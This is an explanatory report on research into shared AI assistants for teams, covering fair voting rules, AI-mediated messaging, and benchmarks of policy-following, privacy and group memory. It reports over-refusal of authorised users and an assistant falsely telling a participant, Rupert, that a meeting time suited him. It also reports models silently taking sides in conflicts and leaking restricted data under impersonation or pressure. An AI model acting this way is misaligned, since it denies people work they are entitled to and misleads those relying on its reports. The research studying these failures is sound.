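*Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) defines two levels of protection against false reports. A rule is strategyproof if no false report can increase a member's total wins across the series. It is online strategyproof if no false report can turn a member's loss on the current decision into a win, given past decisions and what the others report now. The paper proves that the 1/(1 + s) rule and Perpetual Phragmén are online strategyproof. Online strategyproofness is useful when members care mainly about today's decision,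 but it doesn't stop them from lying now to gain influence later.

Under Perpetual Phragmén, for example, a member can gain by lying within two decisions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree on the first decision and want three different things in the second. If they are honest, each carries a load of 1/3 after the first decision, and a tie-break settles the second. If the tie-break would go against Chloe, she can pretend to oppose the first choice. That choice still wins, but Ana and Ben now carry 1/2 each and Chloe carries nothing, so she wins the second decision.

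A member who lies can also weaken the protection of those who agree with them. In a team of six, Perpetual Phragmén guarantees that three members who agree on 60 decisions will get at least 30 outcomes that please at least one of them. If one of the three hides their agreement, the guarantee for the other two falls to 20.

Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that is both strategyproof and proportional, and think it reasonable to conjecture that none exists. A fixed rota is strategyproof and nearly proportional. The assistant picks something Chloe approves on her turn and ignores her reports on other turns, so she has no reason to lie. Early on, a rota can be unfair to a group. In a team of four, two members who agree deserve one of the first two decisions, but they may get neither if the rota starts with the other two. Borodin and Lueger prove that this shortfall never grows beyond a fixed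 number of decisions, so it matters little after a year.

A rota may therefore be worthwhile in a team whose members distrust one another. A family that can talk openly about exaggeration would probably do better with a rule that considers everyone's wishes.

A similar conflict arises when members share a resource such as computing time. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies rules under which members who lend their share early get priority in recovering it later. If such a rule treats everyone alike, it can be strategyproof or Pareto efficient (no member can be helped without harming another), but not both.

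### An assistant that passes messages between colleagues

Members may also mislead one another, and an assistant that carries their messages can influence how honest they are. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models a firm with two regional managers. Each manager knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less, and privately prefers a stronger or weaker response than the firm does. The assistant serves the firm and has a forecast of how large the adjustments should be. It publishes some or all of the forecast and forwards each manager's report to the other unchanged. Each manager then chooses an action.

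In a simple case, the forecast is θ and local conditions call for more activity. The firm wants an increase of θ, a keen manager wants θ + 1, and a cautious one wants θ − 1. Each manager's loss is (1 − γ) times the squared distance between their action and their preferred action, plus γ times the squared distance between the two managers' actions. A higher γ means coordination matters more.

Suppose γ is 0.2. A colleague then makes a sixth of the increase that a manager's report implies the manager wants. When the forecast is 1.1, a cautious manager wants an increase of 0.1. An honest report produces an increase of about 0.02, while pretending to be keen produces 0.35, which is far too much. When the forecast is 1.3, the cautious manager wants 0.3. An honest report produces only 0.05 and a false one 0.38, which is closer to the target, so the manager exaggerates. Cautious managers start to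 exaggerate when the forecast passes 1 + γ, which is 1.2 here. Above that, managers can still report local conditions credibly, but not their preferences.

A precise forecast can therefore make reports less truthful. If every forecast from 1.01 to 1.35 is equally likely, the firm does best to publish the same message for all forecasts between about 1.10 and 1.30. The managers then know only that the average is 1.2, and cautious ones gain nothing by exaggerating. This vagueness helps the firm only if γ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When coordination matters more, managers who know each other's preferences accommodate them more than the firm would like. The firm then does best to publish the exact forecast and have managers report only local facts.

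The firm's best policy can leave the managers worse off than if they talked directly without a forecast. In this example they would be fully honest in direct talks, because the average forecast is 1.18. Under the firm's policy, they learn any forecast above 1.30 exactly and then stop sharing their preferences. By Sinchaisri and Wang's formulas, the firm's expected loss is about 0.2 per cent lower than with direct talks, but each manager's is about 0.9 per cent higher. The firm accepts less honesty to make better use of the forecast, while the managers place more value on having their preferences known and accommodated. If they could refuse the assistant, the firm might have to be vague about a wider range of forecasts to get them to accept it. An assistant that treated the managers as its principals would have reason to be vague about that wider range even if they couldn't refuse.

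These differences are small, but they can grow when some managers want to move in the opposite direction from the firm. In one such case, with γ at 0.9, withholding part of the forecast reduced the firm's loss by about 4.9 per cent and raised the managers' average loss by about 3.7 per cent, compared with publishing all of it.

When the assistant shares its forecast also matters. Suppose forecasts range from 0 to 2, and the assistant reveals only whether the forecast is above or below 1. If cautious managers hear that the forecast is below 1 before they report, they have a reason to misreport even local facts. If they hear it only after they report, they report those facts truthfully. An assistant could therefore ask each member for the facts first, then share its forecast before they act.

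When people work together repeatedly, a false claim about preferences also affects later decisions. Sinchaisri and Wang extend their model to two periods. If γ is 0.2 and the second period matters as much as the first, managers can reveal their preferences honestly at the start as long as the current forecast and the mean later forecast average at most 1.2. High expected forecasts encourage exaggeration, while low ones discourage it because the colleague would later respond too strongly to a false claim. The managers in this model can't see each other's actions or results between periods, whereas members of a real team would have months to notice that a colleague's claims did not match their behaviour.

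## Tests of one assistant given conflicting instructions

An assistant can badly apply even a sensible rule that a team has agreed on for settling conflicts. The most detailed test of this is Muses-Bench, which Yang and colleagues ran on 26 models. The models have to choose between people's requests and carry them out, guard restricted information, and schedule meetings. A written policy determines the right answer every time, so the scores measure how well a model follows a policy when several people are involved, not how fairly it would treat them without one.

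The people are fictional. Each has a job, a temperament, a working style and an attitude to security. On the ten-point scale of authority, chief executives are at 9 or 10, product managers at 6, senior engineers at 4 and interns at 1.

### Choosing requests and carrying them out

In 304 of the scenarios, between two and ten users send requests, and the model lists which it accepts and which it refuses. The group's stated objective and the users' ranks determine the right list. For example, a chief executive wants to stop work on a new product and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog.

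The selection score, F1, falls both when a model accepts a request it should refuse and when it refuses one it should accept. It is twice the number of requests the model rightly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept three requests and accepts those three and one more, it scores 2 × 3 ÷ (4 + 3), or about 86 per cent. If it accepts only one of the three and nothing else, it scores 50 per cent.

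Another 1,298 scenarios test execution. The model writes replies for the users, and software checks them against simple requirements, such as keeping a report under 100 words. The execution score is the share of requirements met. All the requests arrive together and the model answers once, so nobody can object or explain.

The table gives scores out of 100 for seven of the models. "Service" is the share of authorised people who received the restricted information they asked for, and the average covers all five scores.

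| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Service | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
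| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 | 41.8 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has the best average. Several models choose between requests almost perfectly, but GPT-5.2 accepted only 45.8 per cent of the requests it should have accepted, and it found exactly the right set in 11.2 per cent of scenarios. If a team's assistant made such errors mostly on one person's requests, it would systematically ignore that person. The scores are averages over many different groups, so we can't tell from them whether one kind of member suffers most.

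Execution scores fall when users' requests conflict. GPT-5.6-Sol scores 94.2 with compatible requests and 86.8 with conflicting ones. GLM-5.3 falls from 94.2 to 91.2, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 86 to 62.

The conflict may not explain all of this, because the requests in the conflict scenarios may be harder to carry out even on their own. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving four models one user's request alone. For the conflict scenarios, they used the request of a user with the highest authority. This table shows the execution scores.

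| Model | Compatible requests, all users | Compatible requests, one user | Conflicting requests, all users | Conflicting requests, top user only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9 | 87.3 | 73.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 61.0 | 49.7 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0 | 66.9 | 60.2 | 71.2 |

Removing the other users raised Qwen3-30B's score by 11 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 6, so the conflict itself had hurt their performance. It made no real difference to GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower without the other users. These two stronger models apparently did worse in the conflict scenarios only because the requests there were harder. GPT-5.6-Sol was not tested this way, so its fall of 7.4 points could have either cause. Yang and colleagues also tried a fuller written policy and a filter on lower-ranking requests, but neither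 helped every model.

In another test relevant to teams that divide authority by area, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 70.3 to 63.6, which suggests that it partly relied on titles. With most of these models, Femi could probably have the final say on card payments despite his junior title, if someone wrote this down. However, the test gave the models a number for each person's authority, not a list of the areas each person controlled.

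### Guarding restricted information

In the privacy scenarios, the model manages a resource such as a salary database and has a list of people allowed to see it. An engineer might ask about possible pay cuts while the head of human resources asks for total salary spending. In some versions, people without permission claim to have it, say the matter is urgent or pretend to be someone else.

The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who got neither the restricted information nor a promise of access. A model that refused everyone would score 100 for privacy and 0 for service. GPT-5.6-Sol protects information almost perfectly, but about four in ten authorised people don't get what they are entitled to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 serves nearly all of them but leaks far more. GLM-5.3 does well on both measures, so a model can protect information and still serve authorised people.

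A mistaken refusal can also harm a team member. Someone who can't get the budget figures they are responsible for may have to go through a colleague whom the assistant trusts more readily.

The presence of other people can cause these refusals. When Yang and colleagues reran GPT-5.2's conversations with only one person speaking, authorised people got their information 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent in a group. But GPT-5.2 was also easier to trick in private, and its privacy score fell from 100 in the group to 68.1 when it was alone with the person seeking unauthorised access. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, protected information better in private than in a group. A developer therefore can't predict how an assistant will treat a group by testing it with one person at a time.

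Privacy protection also weakens as conversations continue. Claude Sonnet 5's score falls from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, by which point about 9% of unauthorised people have got the information or been promised it. In one conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to open a protected vault but later gave away the session ID while still insisting that access was forbidden.

Most of the decline comes in the first six rounds, after which scores tend to level off, so these results don't show that an assistant used for months would eventually leak everything. Most colleagues also don't spend ten rounds trying to trick their assistant. But a leak is permanent. If Ben learns Chloe's salary in March, he will still know it even if the assistant leaks nothing from April onwards.

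### Scheduling a meeting

Scheduling meetings is the hardest task for most of the models. Users are free at different times, and the model must find a time that every required person can attend. In half of the 216 scenarios, users state their availability at the start, while in the other half they withhold some of it until the model asks. GLM-5.3 succeeds in 85.2 per cent of the easier cases and 75.0 per cent of the harder ones.

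Llama 3 70B reported a consensus on a meeting time that a required participant had ruled out. The participant, Rupert, had said he was free on Wednesday only at 11.00 or 14.00 because he had to maintain a critical system. The model announced 10.30, told Rupert it had found a time that worked for him too, and listed him as attending. This failure would matter a great deal to a team, because anyone who later read the record would think Rupert had got what he wanted.

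Most of the difficulty comes from keeping track of separate people. When Yang and colleagues gave four models the same sets of free hours but let a single organiser answer for everyone, success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 63.0 to 94.4 per cent when the availability was known from the start. A team might get a similar benefit if the assistant could read a shared calendar that members filled in, although a calendar can't show which appointments someone would be willing to move.

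Another test used groups of 2 to 20 people. As the groups grew, success fell substantially and conversations took more turns. The same assistant may therefore get much better results for a family of four than for a department of 20.

These success rates depend on which model plays the users. DeepSeek-V3 played them in the main tests. When GPT-4o-mini played them instead, the success rates of three models fell by 3 to 28 points, because GPT-4o-mini followed its negotiating instructions less reliably. Real colleagues could be easier or harder to deal with than either model.

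Yang and colleagues also asked people to rate 30 privacy cases and 30 meeting cases from 1 to 5, with three raters per case. They rated how plausible the scenario was (4.18 on average), whether it really required telling users apart (4.75), and whether the assistant's reply broke the policy or missed the goal (4.67). Nobody rated the conflicts between requests in this way, and the raters weren't asked whether following the policy was fair. The scheduling task also provides little evidence about how to choose who should lose out, because a successful meeting suits every required person.

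### Many ranks at once

A large organisation may have more ranks than a model can easily keep in order. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. Each instruction has a numbered tag, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the lower number. In the 427 programming tasks, one instruction might specify two-space indents, another four-space indents and another tabs. The best of the ten models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 per cent of all the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.5 per cent, even though OpenAI had reported scores above 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

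This looks much worse than the scores on Muses-Bench, but the marking is much stricter. A model passes a task only if it follows every winning instruction, and in the programming tasks its code must work too. Those tasks have six winning instructions on average. A model that followed each of six instructions 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all six only 53 per cent of the time.

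Zhang and colleagues compared programming tasks that had six levels and no conflicts with tasks that had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Models scored between 6.8 and 24.1 points lower on the 12-level tasks, so strict marking doesn't explain everything. A team would mostly avoid this problem if it asked its assistant for one thing at a time, but not if it asked for a long report written under everyone's standing instructions.

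How a team writes down its ranks can also matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the order 1, 2, 3 with scores in which the highest number wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points on the programming tasks. In another test, they changed the scores by up to 3 without changing anyone's place in the order. For five of six models, between 8 and 17 per cent of the tasks switched from pass to fail or the reverse. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but a team that revises its list of ranks should check that the assistant's decisions haven't changed for people whose position stayed the same.

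Zhang and colleagues published these results in April 2026, and newer models may do considerably better. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which passed 15.5 per cent of the programming tasks with no reasoning and 60.9 per cent with a high level of it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that reasoning also helped in simpler tasks with up to six priority levels. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-122B followed the stated priority in 95.4 per cent of the replies that followed any of the instructions, up from 75.7 per cent. The same model passed only 19.7 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' programming tasks, which required it to settle many conflicts at once.

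ManyIH-Bench also has a rule for instructions of equal rank, which is to follow whichever comes later. But conflicting instructions in the tasks always have different ranks, so the results don't show how models would treat Ana and Chloe.

### Conflicts the assistant doesn't mention

If an assistant can't tell whose request should win, it can at least point out the conflict. Models seem able to notice conflicts. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on contradictory instructions within users' prompts and reports average F1 scores for detection of 91.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 87.3 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Yet the models rarely told the user about a conflict or asked what to do.

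Laddha and colleagues found even less disclosure when they gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions. A search for typical phrases found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of the two instructions. The search may have missed unusual wording, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Someone who gives an assistant contradictory instructions can usually see from the result which one it followed, and correct it. But Chloe, like Femi with his deadline, may not know that the assistant decided against her.

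The order of the text may decide whose instruction an assistant follows. Laddha and colleagues put a user's instruction and a conflicting note from the assistant's memory into the same message. The assistant followed whichever came first between 72 and 95 per cent of the time, depending on the model and whether reasoning was on. When the two arrived in separate messages, it followed the first 23 to 63 per cent of the time.

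If a product gathers the team's requests into one message each Friday and sorts them by name, Ana's will always come before Chloe's, and the assistant might favor Ana every week just because of that order. Laddha and colleagues didn't test instructions from two teammates, so this risk is unconfirmed. Developers can easily check for it by sending the same requests in both orders.

### Members of equal standing

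In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a dispute between equals. They told five small and mid-sized models to be two opposed characters at once, such as a buyer and a seller or a risk-taker and a cautious person. The characters had equal authority, and the prompt gave no rule for choosing between them. When asked directly whether they could satisfy both, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72 per cent of answers. In ordinary tasks, they acknowledged one in only 22 per cent of replies and mentioned some tension in another 36 per cent.

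The models took one side in 45 per cent of replies, blended the two views in 30 per cent and presented them separately in 23 per cent. They declined to answer or asked which character to follow in only 2 per cent, although asking would often be the best response when two colleagues have an equal right to decide.

Across all eight pairs of characters, neither side had much of an advantage, with 52 per cent of the one-sided replies going one way and 48 per cent the other. Individual pairs were much less balanced. With the buyer and seller, for example, replies sided with the buyer 48 per cent of the time and with the seller 14 per cent. Of the replies to this pair that looked like compromises, 62 per cent leaned towards the buyer. An audit of a shared assistant could miss this kind of imbalance if it added up wins over many kinds of dispute, because the totals might look even while the person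 who argues for caution loses every argument about risk.

This setup still differs from a real team, since a single prompt described both characters and nobody had anything at stake. Another language model also judged which way each reply leaned. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the characters made little difference, whereas the order of the short instructions did matter in the test by Laddha and colleagues. Models took sides more often when the prompt was worded to merge both sets of traits into one person, without naming the characters.

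*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an assistant on a task in which several people count equally. The assistant plans a trip for a group of two to six, most of them simulated travellers with private wishes about sights, food, hotels and budgets. Satisfying a strong wish adds 2 points to that person's utility and breaking one subtracts 2, while weaker wishes count for 1. The assistant can ask someone to compromise or split the group for part of the trip, but either choice loses points.

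The fairness score is the lowest utility in the group divided by the highest, times 100. If three travellers end up with 12, 9 and 6 points, the score is 50. The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 54.2, and GPT-5.1 averaged 48.1. So in a typical plan, the worst-off traveller got about half as many points as the best-off one.

It isn't clear how much more fairly anyone could have treated the travellers, because one with many strong wishes can earn more points than one who is easy to please, and some groups may have no plan that treats everyone alike. The models also struggled with more basic tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recorded 64 per cent of the travellers' preferences, but no other model recorded more than 31 per cent. No model produced a workable itinerary more than 12 per cent of the time. An assistant can hardly be fair to people whose wishes it doesn't know, and these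 travellers mostly speak only when the assistant addresses them, so it has to ask them what they want, as it would with a quiet colleague.

Without an agreed rule, it can also be hard to tell how an assistant made its choice. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) cites work by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile on recommendations for groups. They found that a model's recommendations can resemble those of a standard method of combining preferences even when its explanations don't clearly match them. Members who want to know which rule their assistant follows should look at its decisions as well as its explanations.

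Each trip in Cheng and colleagues' test is also a single plan. One traveller will usually be the least satisfied, and a family may not mind if that is the grandfather this summer and a teenager the next. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer histories, taken from 50 real group chats with an assistant. On requests for help, the best score was 0.505 when a reply depended on one remembered fact and 0.303 when it depended on facts that had changed or conflicted. But in the latter cases the conversation had already established which fact was current, and the assistant only had to use it. None of these tests follows the same people through a series of contested decisions, so an assistant could get the same score whether Chloe lost all 12 or the three colleagues lost four each.

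## Tests of whether an assistant remembers who wanted what

Turn-taking rules rely on a record of who asked for what and who lost, which an assistant could keep as a simple table. Most memory software instead saves short notes in ordinary language, because having a model reread months of messages before every reply is expensive. Developers designed most of this software for one person talking to one assistant, where it is almost always clear whose wish a note describes.

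### Four steps that can lose a member

The software first has a language model read the new messages and write down the facts that seem worth keeping. People often object politely, so if Chloe writes "I'd rather meet in the afternoon, but go ahead", the model may record that she agreed.

The software then attaches each fact to a person or to the group. Suppose Ana mentions that Chloe can't do mornings in March. If the software files facts under whoever wrote the message, it may record that Ana can't do mornings and record nothing about Chloe.

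Next, the software compares the new fact with its older notes and may add it, merge it with an older note or replace one. Replacement favours whoever writes last, as OpenAI's rule about later messages does, but it also removes the earlier request from the record. If Chloe asks on Monday for the afternoon and Ben asks on Tuesday for the morning, software that treats both requests as the team's preference will keep only Ben's.

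Finally, when someone makes a request, the software retrieves a few notes, usually those closest to it in wording or meaning. "Book next week's planning meeting" is closer to a note that the planning meeting is in the morning than to one about Chloe's hospital appointments.

### Chloe's objection in week 3

Suppose the assistant again applies the 1/(1 + s) rule to the weekly dispute among Ana, Ben and Chloe, updating the satisfaction counts only after contested decisions. The morning (X) wins in week 1 and the afternoon (Y) wins in week 2. In week 3, Chloe objects and loses, and the software saves the note "the team prefers X". The note's effect depends on what the assistant does next.

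| What the assistant does | Weeks Chloe wins | Her longest dry spell |
|---|---|---|
| Records every objection correctly | 2, 5, 8, 11 | 2 weeks |
| Records week 3 as an agreement, then records correctly | 2, 6, 9, 12 | 3 weeks |
| Records every defeat from week 3 as an agreement | 2 | 10 weeks |
| Treats the note as settled and stops asking | 2 | 10 weeks |

If the assistant loses the record of one of Chloe's objections, her next turn comes a week late. Losing these records repeatedly is far worse, because the assistant then never adds Ana and Ben's wins to their counts. Everyone's count stays at 1, so X beats Y by 1 to 1/2 every week. The assistant applies the agreed rule correctly, but to false records. Anyone who checked those records would find only two contested decisions, one won by each side.

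A better note would be "Week 3: Ana and Ben wanted X, Chloe wanted Y, X chosen". *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), which compares ways of remembering group discussions, includes a suitable instruction telling the model to keep every distinct piece of evidence, any uncertainty and any disagreement. The notes can also carry tags listing who stated each point.

Without such an instruction, summaries may favour the majority. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI. Every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view. A team of three is much smaller, but its assistant may also write one sentence for everybody.

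### Who said it, and about whom

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tests memory software on 43 simulated groups of friends, relatives, hobbyists and acquaintances. The groups have 4 to 30 members each, 430 in all, who chat over 348 sessions. The software reads the sessions in order, and a model then answers 1,031 questions using only the notes the software saved. Most of the relevant facts appear only indirectly, through behaviour, complaints or a change of subject. In one question, the model must infer from a member's reply what she really thought of a plan the group had just settled on.

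The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for four open-source memory systems, two experimental designs by Owolabi, and two comparisons that keep the original messages. "Attribution" covers questions about who expressed a view, "decisions" covers what a group decided and who dissented, and "changes" covers preferences that shifted.

| Method | All questions | Attribution | Decisions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
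| Whole conversation in the prompt | 0.370 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Search of the original messages | 0.346 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Graphiti | 0.178 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| LangMem | 0.162 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Mem0 | 0.143 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Cognee | 0.120 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Subject-Mem (experimental) | 0.321 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| SMG (experimental) | 0.214 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

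GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, answered the questions in every case. Owolabi chose it because a stronger model might fill gaps in the notes by guessing. Today's models would probably score higher overall, but they couldn't recover an objection that the software never saved. When Owolabi substituted GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on part of the test, all four open-source systems still did worse than a search of the original messages.

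The easiest of the faults to fix is filing a statement under its speaker instead of the person it describes. Subject-Mem changes only this step and raises the attribution score to 0.78, compared with 0.46 for the best open-source system.

The evidence on dissent is weaker. In some systems, a group's consensus overwrites a member's objection. SMG keeps a separate link between a member and any group norm they reject, and it scored best on questions about decisions. But there were only 81 of these questions, all multiple choice, and the margins of error overlap. SMG also scored only slightly higher than LangMem, 0.46 against 0.44, on whether a group's norm applied to a particular member.

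Ordering preferences by recency alone can also hide the fact that a preference changed. If Chloe accepted mornings until her hospital appointments began in week 6, software that keeps only her latest preference will suggest she always objected. An assistant that rebuilt her satisfaction count from that note would wrongly record her earlier weeks as defeats. SMG links each new preference to the old one but still scores only 0.10 on changes. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.28 even with the whole conversation, so storage isn't the only difficulty.

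*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Muses-Bench, reports similar results for simulated workplace chats in technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Each field has 30,000 messages from 6 to 18 people. The right answer to a question can depend on who asks it, since an engineer and a manager may use the same word differently.

The best memory system, Hindsight, answered 46.0 per cent of the questions correctly. A plain keyword search of the messages scored 43.2 per cent, beating the other four memory systems. On questions about decisions that had changed, no system scored above 27.1 per cent, and Mem0 scored 4.7 per cent. These scores understate how well the systems would handle ordinary questions, because Yang, Lai and colleagues kept only questions that a competent search-based system had failed to answer.

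Most errors occurred because the software did not find the necessary message. This happened on 41 to 79 per cent of questions, depending on the system. On another 7 to 24 per cent, the model had the message and still answered wrongly. Owolabi cites a similar result from *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026). On questions that required several pieces of evidence, Gemini 3 Flash scored 26.5 per cent with the full conversation and 88.4 per cent with only the relevant passages.

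A team should therefore keep its original messages searchable, even if the assistant normally works from notes. For contested decisions, a fixed entry recording each member's wish and the outcome would be safer than messages or notes, because the assistant wouldn't have to reconstruct the count from conversation.

### Remembering a wish and acting on it

An assistant must use what it remembers as well as recall it correctly. In *One Assistant, Many Memories*, Hu and colleagues tested both abilities on real group chats, using 1,374 questions about the past and 1,021 requests for help that depended on it. EverMemOS, the memory system with the best recall, recovered 62.1 per cent of the required facts on average, compared with 57.0 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra with the whole history in its prompt. But EverMemOS did worse on requests for help, scoring 0.247 against 0.431 for the full history.

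The EverMemOS score partly reflects how often the system declined to answer, which it did in 25 of a sample of 60 replies that people checked. The automatic judge was also stricter than the human raters, though it ranked the systems in the same order.

To study the gap more directly, Hu and colleagues found 497 facts that appeared both in a question and in a request. The six memory systems recalled but did not use 21 to 27 per cent of these facts, compared with 11 to 16 per cent for models with the full history. Of all the facts the memory systems left unused, 36 per cent never reached the model that wrote the reply, while the model received the other 64 per cent but did not use them.

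The wording of requests explains part of this. A question such as "Did Chloe object to the morning?" names the fact the assistant needs, while "book the planning meeting" leaves it to work out that her objection matters. When a fact was already in the prompt, memory systems used it for 51 per cent of requests written for the benchmark, but for only 30 per cent of those written by group members themselves. A team that tests its assistant with direct questions could easily overestimate how well it will account for Chloe's objection when it books a meeting.

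Hu and colleagues tried two remedies. One looks for related facts that the request doesn't mention, and the other turns remembered facts into explicit conditions the reply must meet, noting whom each concerns and whether it still applies. Together they raised EverMemOS's score from 0.247 to about 0.29, still well below the score with the full history. For a shared assistant, loading the satisfaction counts before every contested decision, however the request is worded, would be more reliable.

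### Who may see or delete the record

Shared memory is harder to protect than the single resource in each Muses-Bench privacy test, because private facts, permissions and requests to forget accumulate in the same conversation. *GateMem* (2026) tests the protection of shared memory with 91 simulated histories set in hospitals, offices, universities and households, and 2,218 hidden checks.

The checks measure how often authorised people get a complete answer, how often the assistant fails to protect information from others, and how often it fails to treat deleted information as gone. This table gives the percentages for offices and households.

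| Model and memory | Setting | Complete answers | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | Office | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | Household | 73.4 | 16.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history | Office | 90.3 | 19.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history | Household | 85.3 | 17.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | Office | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 |
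| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | Household | 25.5 | 10.3 | 9.2 |

The failure rates are somewhat higher than the rate of actual leaks because they include replies that revealed nothing but took the wrong kind of action. Even so, they are high for an assistant that a whole family confides in. Leaks can also be subtle, as when one assistant confirmed deleted information after someone guessed it and asked a yes-or-no question.

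Stricter filtering can also remove information the assistant needs. When the software for GPT-5.4 attached access rules to the messages it retrieved, access failures in households fell from 19.0 to 14.7 per cent, but complete answers also fell, from 51.1 to 39.1 per cent. If a filter hides everything about Chloe's hospital appointments whenever Ana makes a request, the assistant may also miss Chloe's objection to mornings.

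The team can reduce this conflict by storing the reason separately from the outcome. Everyone could see that Chloe wanted Y and the assistant chose X, while only Chloe and people she chooses could see why. Members would need to agree to this beforehand, since in a small team even an unexplained objection may reveal something.

A team also needs rules about who can delete notes. Anyone can remove a note in a Claude channel, so Ana could erase the only record that a decision went against Chloe while tidying up. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared between AI agents, gives each record an owner, a visibility setting, links to its sources and an optional trust label. A team could use the owner field to stop members from deleting one another's objections.

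The source links would help when Chloe deletes something herself. If she removes her message from week 3, the summary "the team prefers X" may survive with no trace of her objection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that a deletion must also remove every copy derived from the original, but that tests of shared memory rarely check this. *GateMem* checks only what the assistant reveals in conversation, so it could miss a deleted fact that remains in the underlying files.

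If the assistant deleted the outcome as well as the reason, Chloe would also lose the turn she had earned by being defeated. The assistant should first tell her this and offer to keep the outcome without the reason.

### From sessions to months

Most of these tests measure the length of a history in messages or sessions instead of weeks. *GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the longest story, and uses television scripts as a substitute for private group chats.

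| Test | Length of the history |
|---|---|
| Owolabi | About eight dated sessions per group, averaging 21 messages each |
| Yang, Lai and colleagues | 30,000 messages per field, in work phases of ten simulated days each |
| *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* | Five projects, each with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Hu and colleagues | 68 to 4,442 real messages per group; one group's history runs from 15 to 24 April |
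| *GateMem* | About 223 messages per history |
| Kim and colleagues | Five consecutive television seasons, about 1,300 sessions |

The questions concern facts about the characters, their relationships and how these change over five seasons, which may cover years of their lives. An assistant could answer all of them and still be unable to report how many of the last 12 disputes each character had won.

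A team can run its own test of whether an assistant remembers who wanted what, using a method from *MEMAUDIT* by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They studied assistants that each served one simulated user and found that even an assistant without memory completed nearly every task. Smoothly booked meetings are therefore poor evidence that an assistant remembers who objected to them. Ma and colleagues instead tried to reconstruct what each user was like from the saved notes, first by reading all of them and then by using the software's normal search.

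After 12 weeks, Chloe's team could ask the assistant to list the disagreements she had won and lost, then compare its answer with the original messages and the full set of notes. If the notes contain her objection from week 3 but the answer omits it, either the search missed it or the model failed to use it. If the notes don't contain it, the software either never saved it or later overwrote it.

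## Tests of one shared assistant against one agent per member

An agent that works only for Chloe is unlikely to record her objection as someone else's. Ana, Ben and Chloe could therefore replace their shared assistant with an agent each and let the three agents settle the meeting time. Paliskara and colleagues compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with teams in which each person has a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for something scarce. The agents in some teams could exchange messages, while those in others, the silent teams, could not. The tests used up to five models, usually with 20 or more runs of each scenario. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

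### Four things to share

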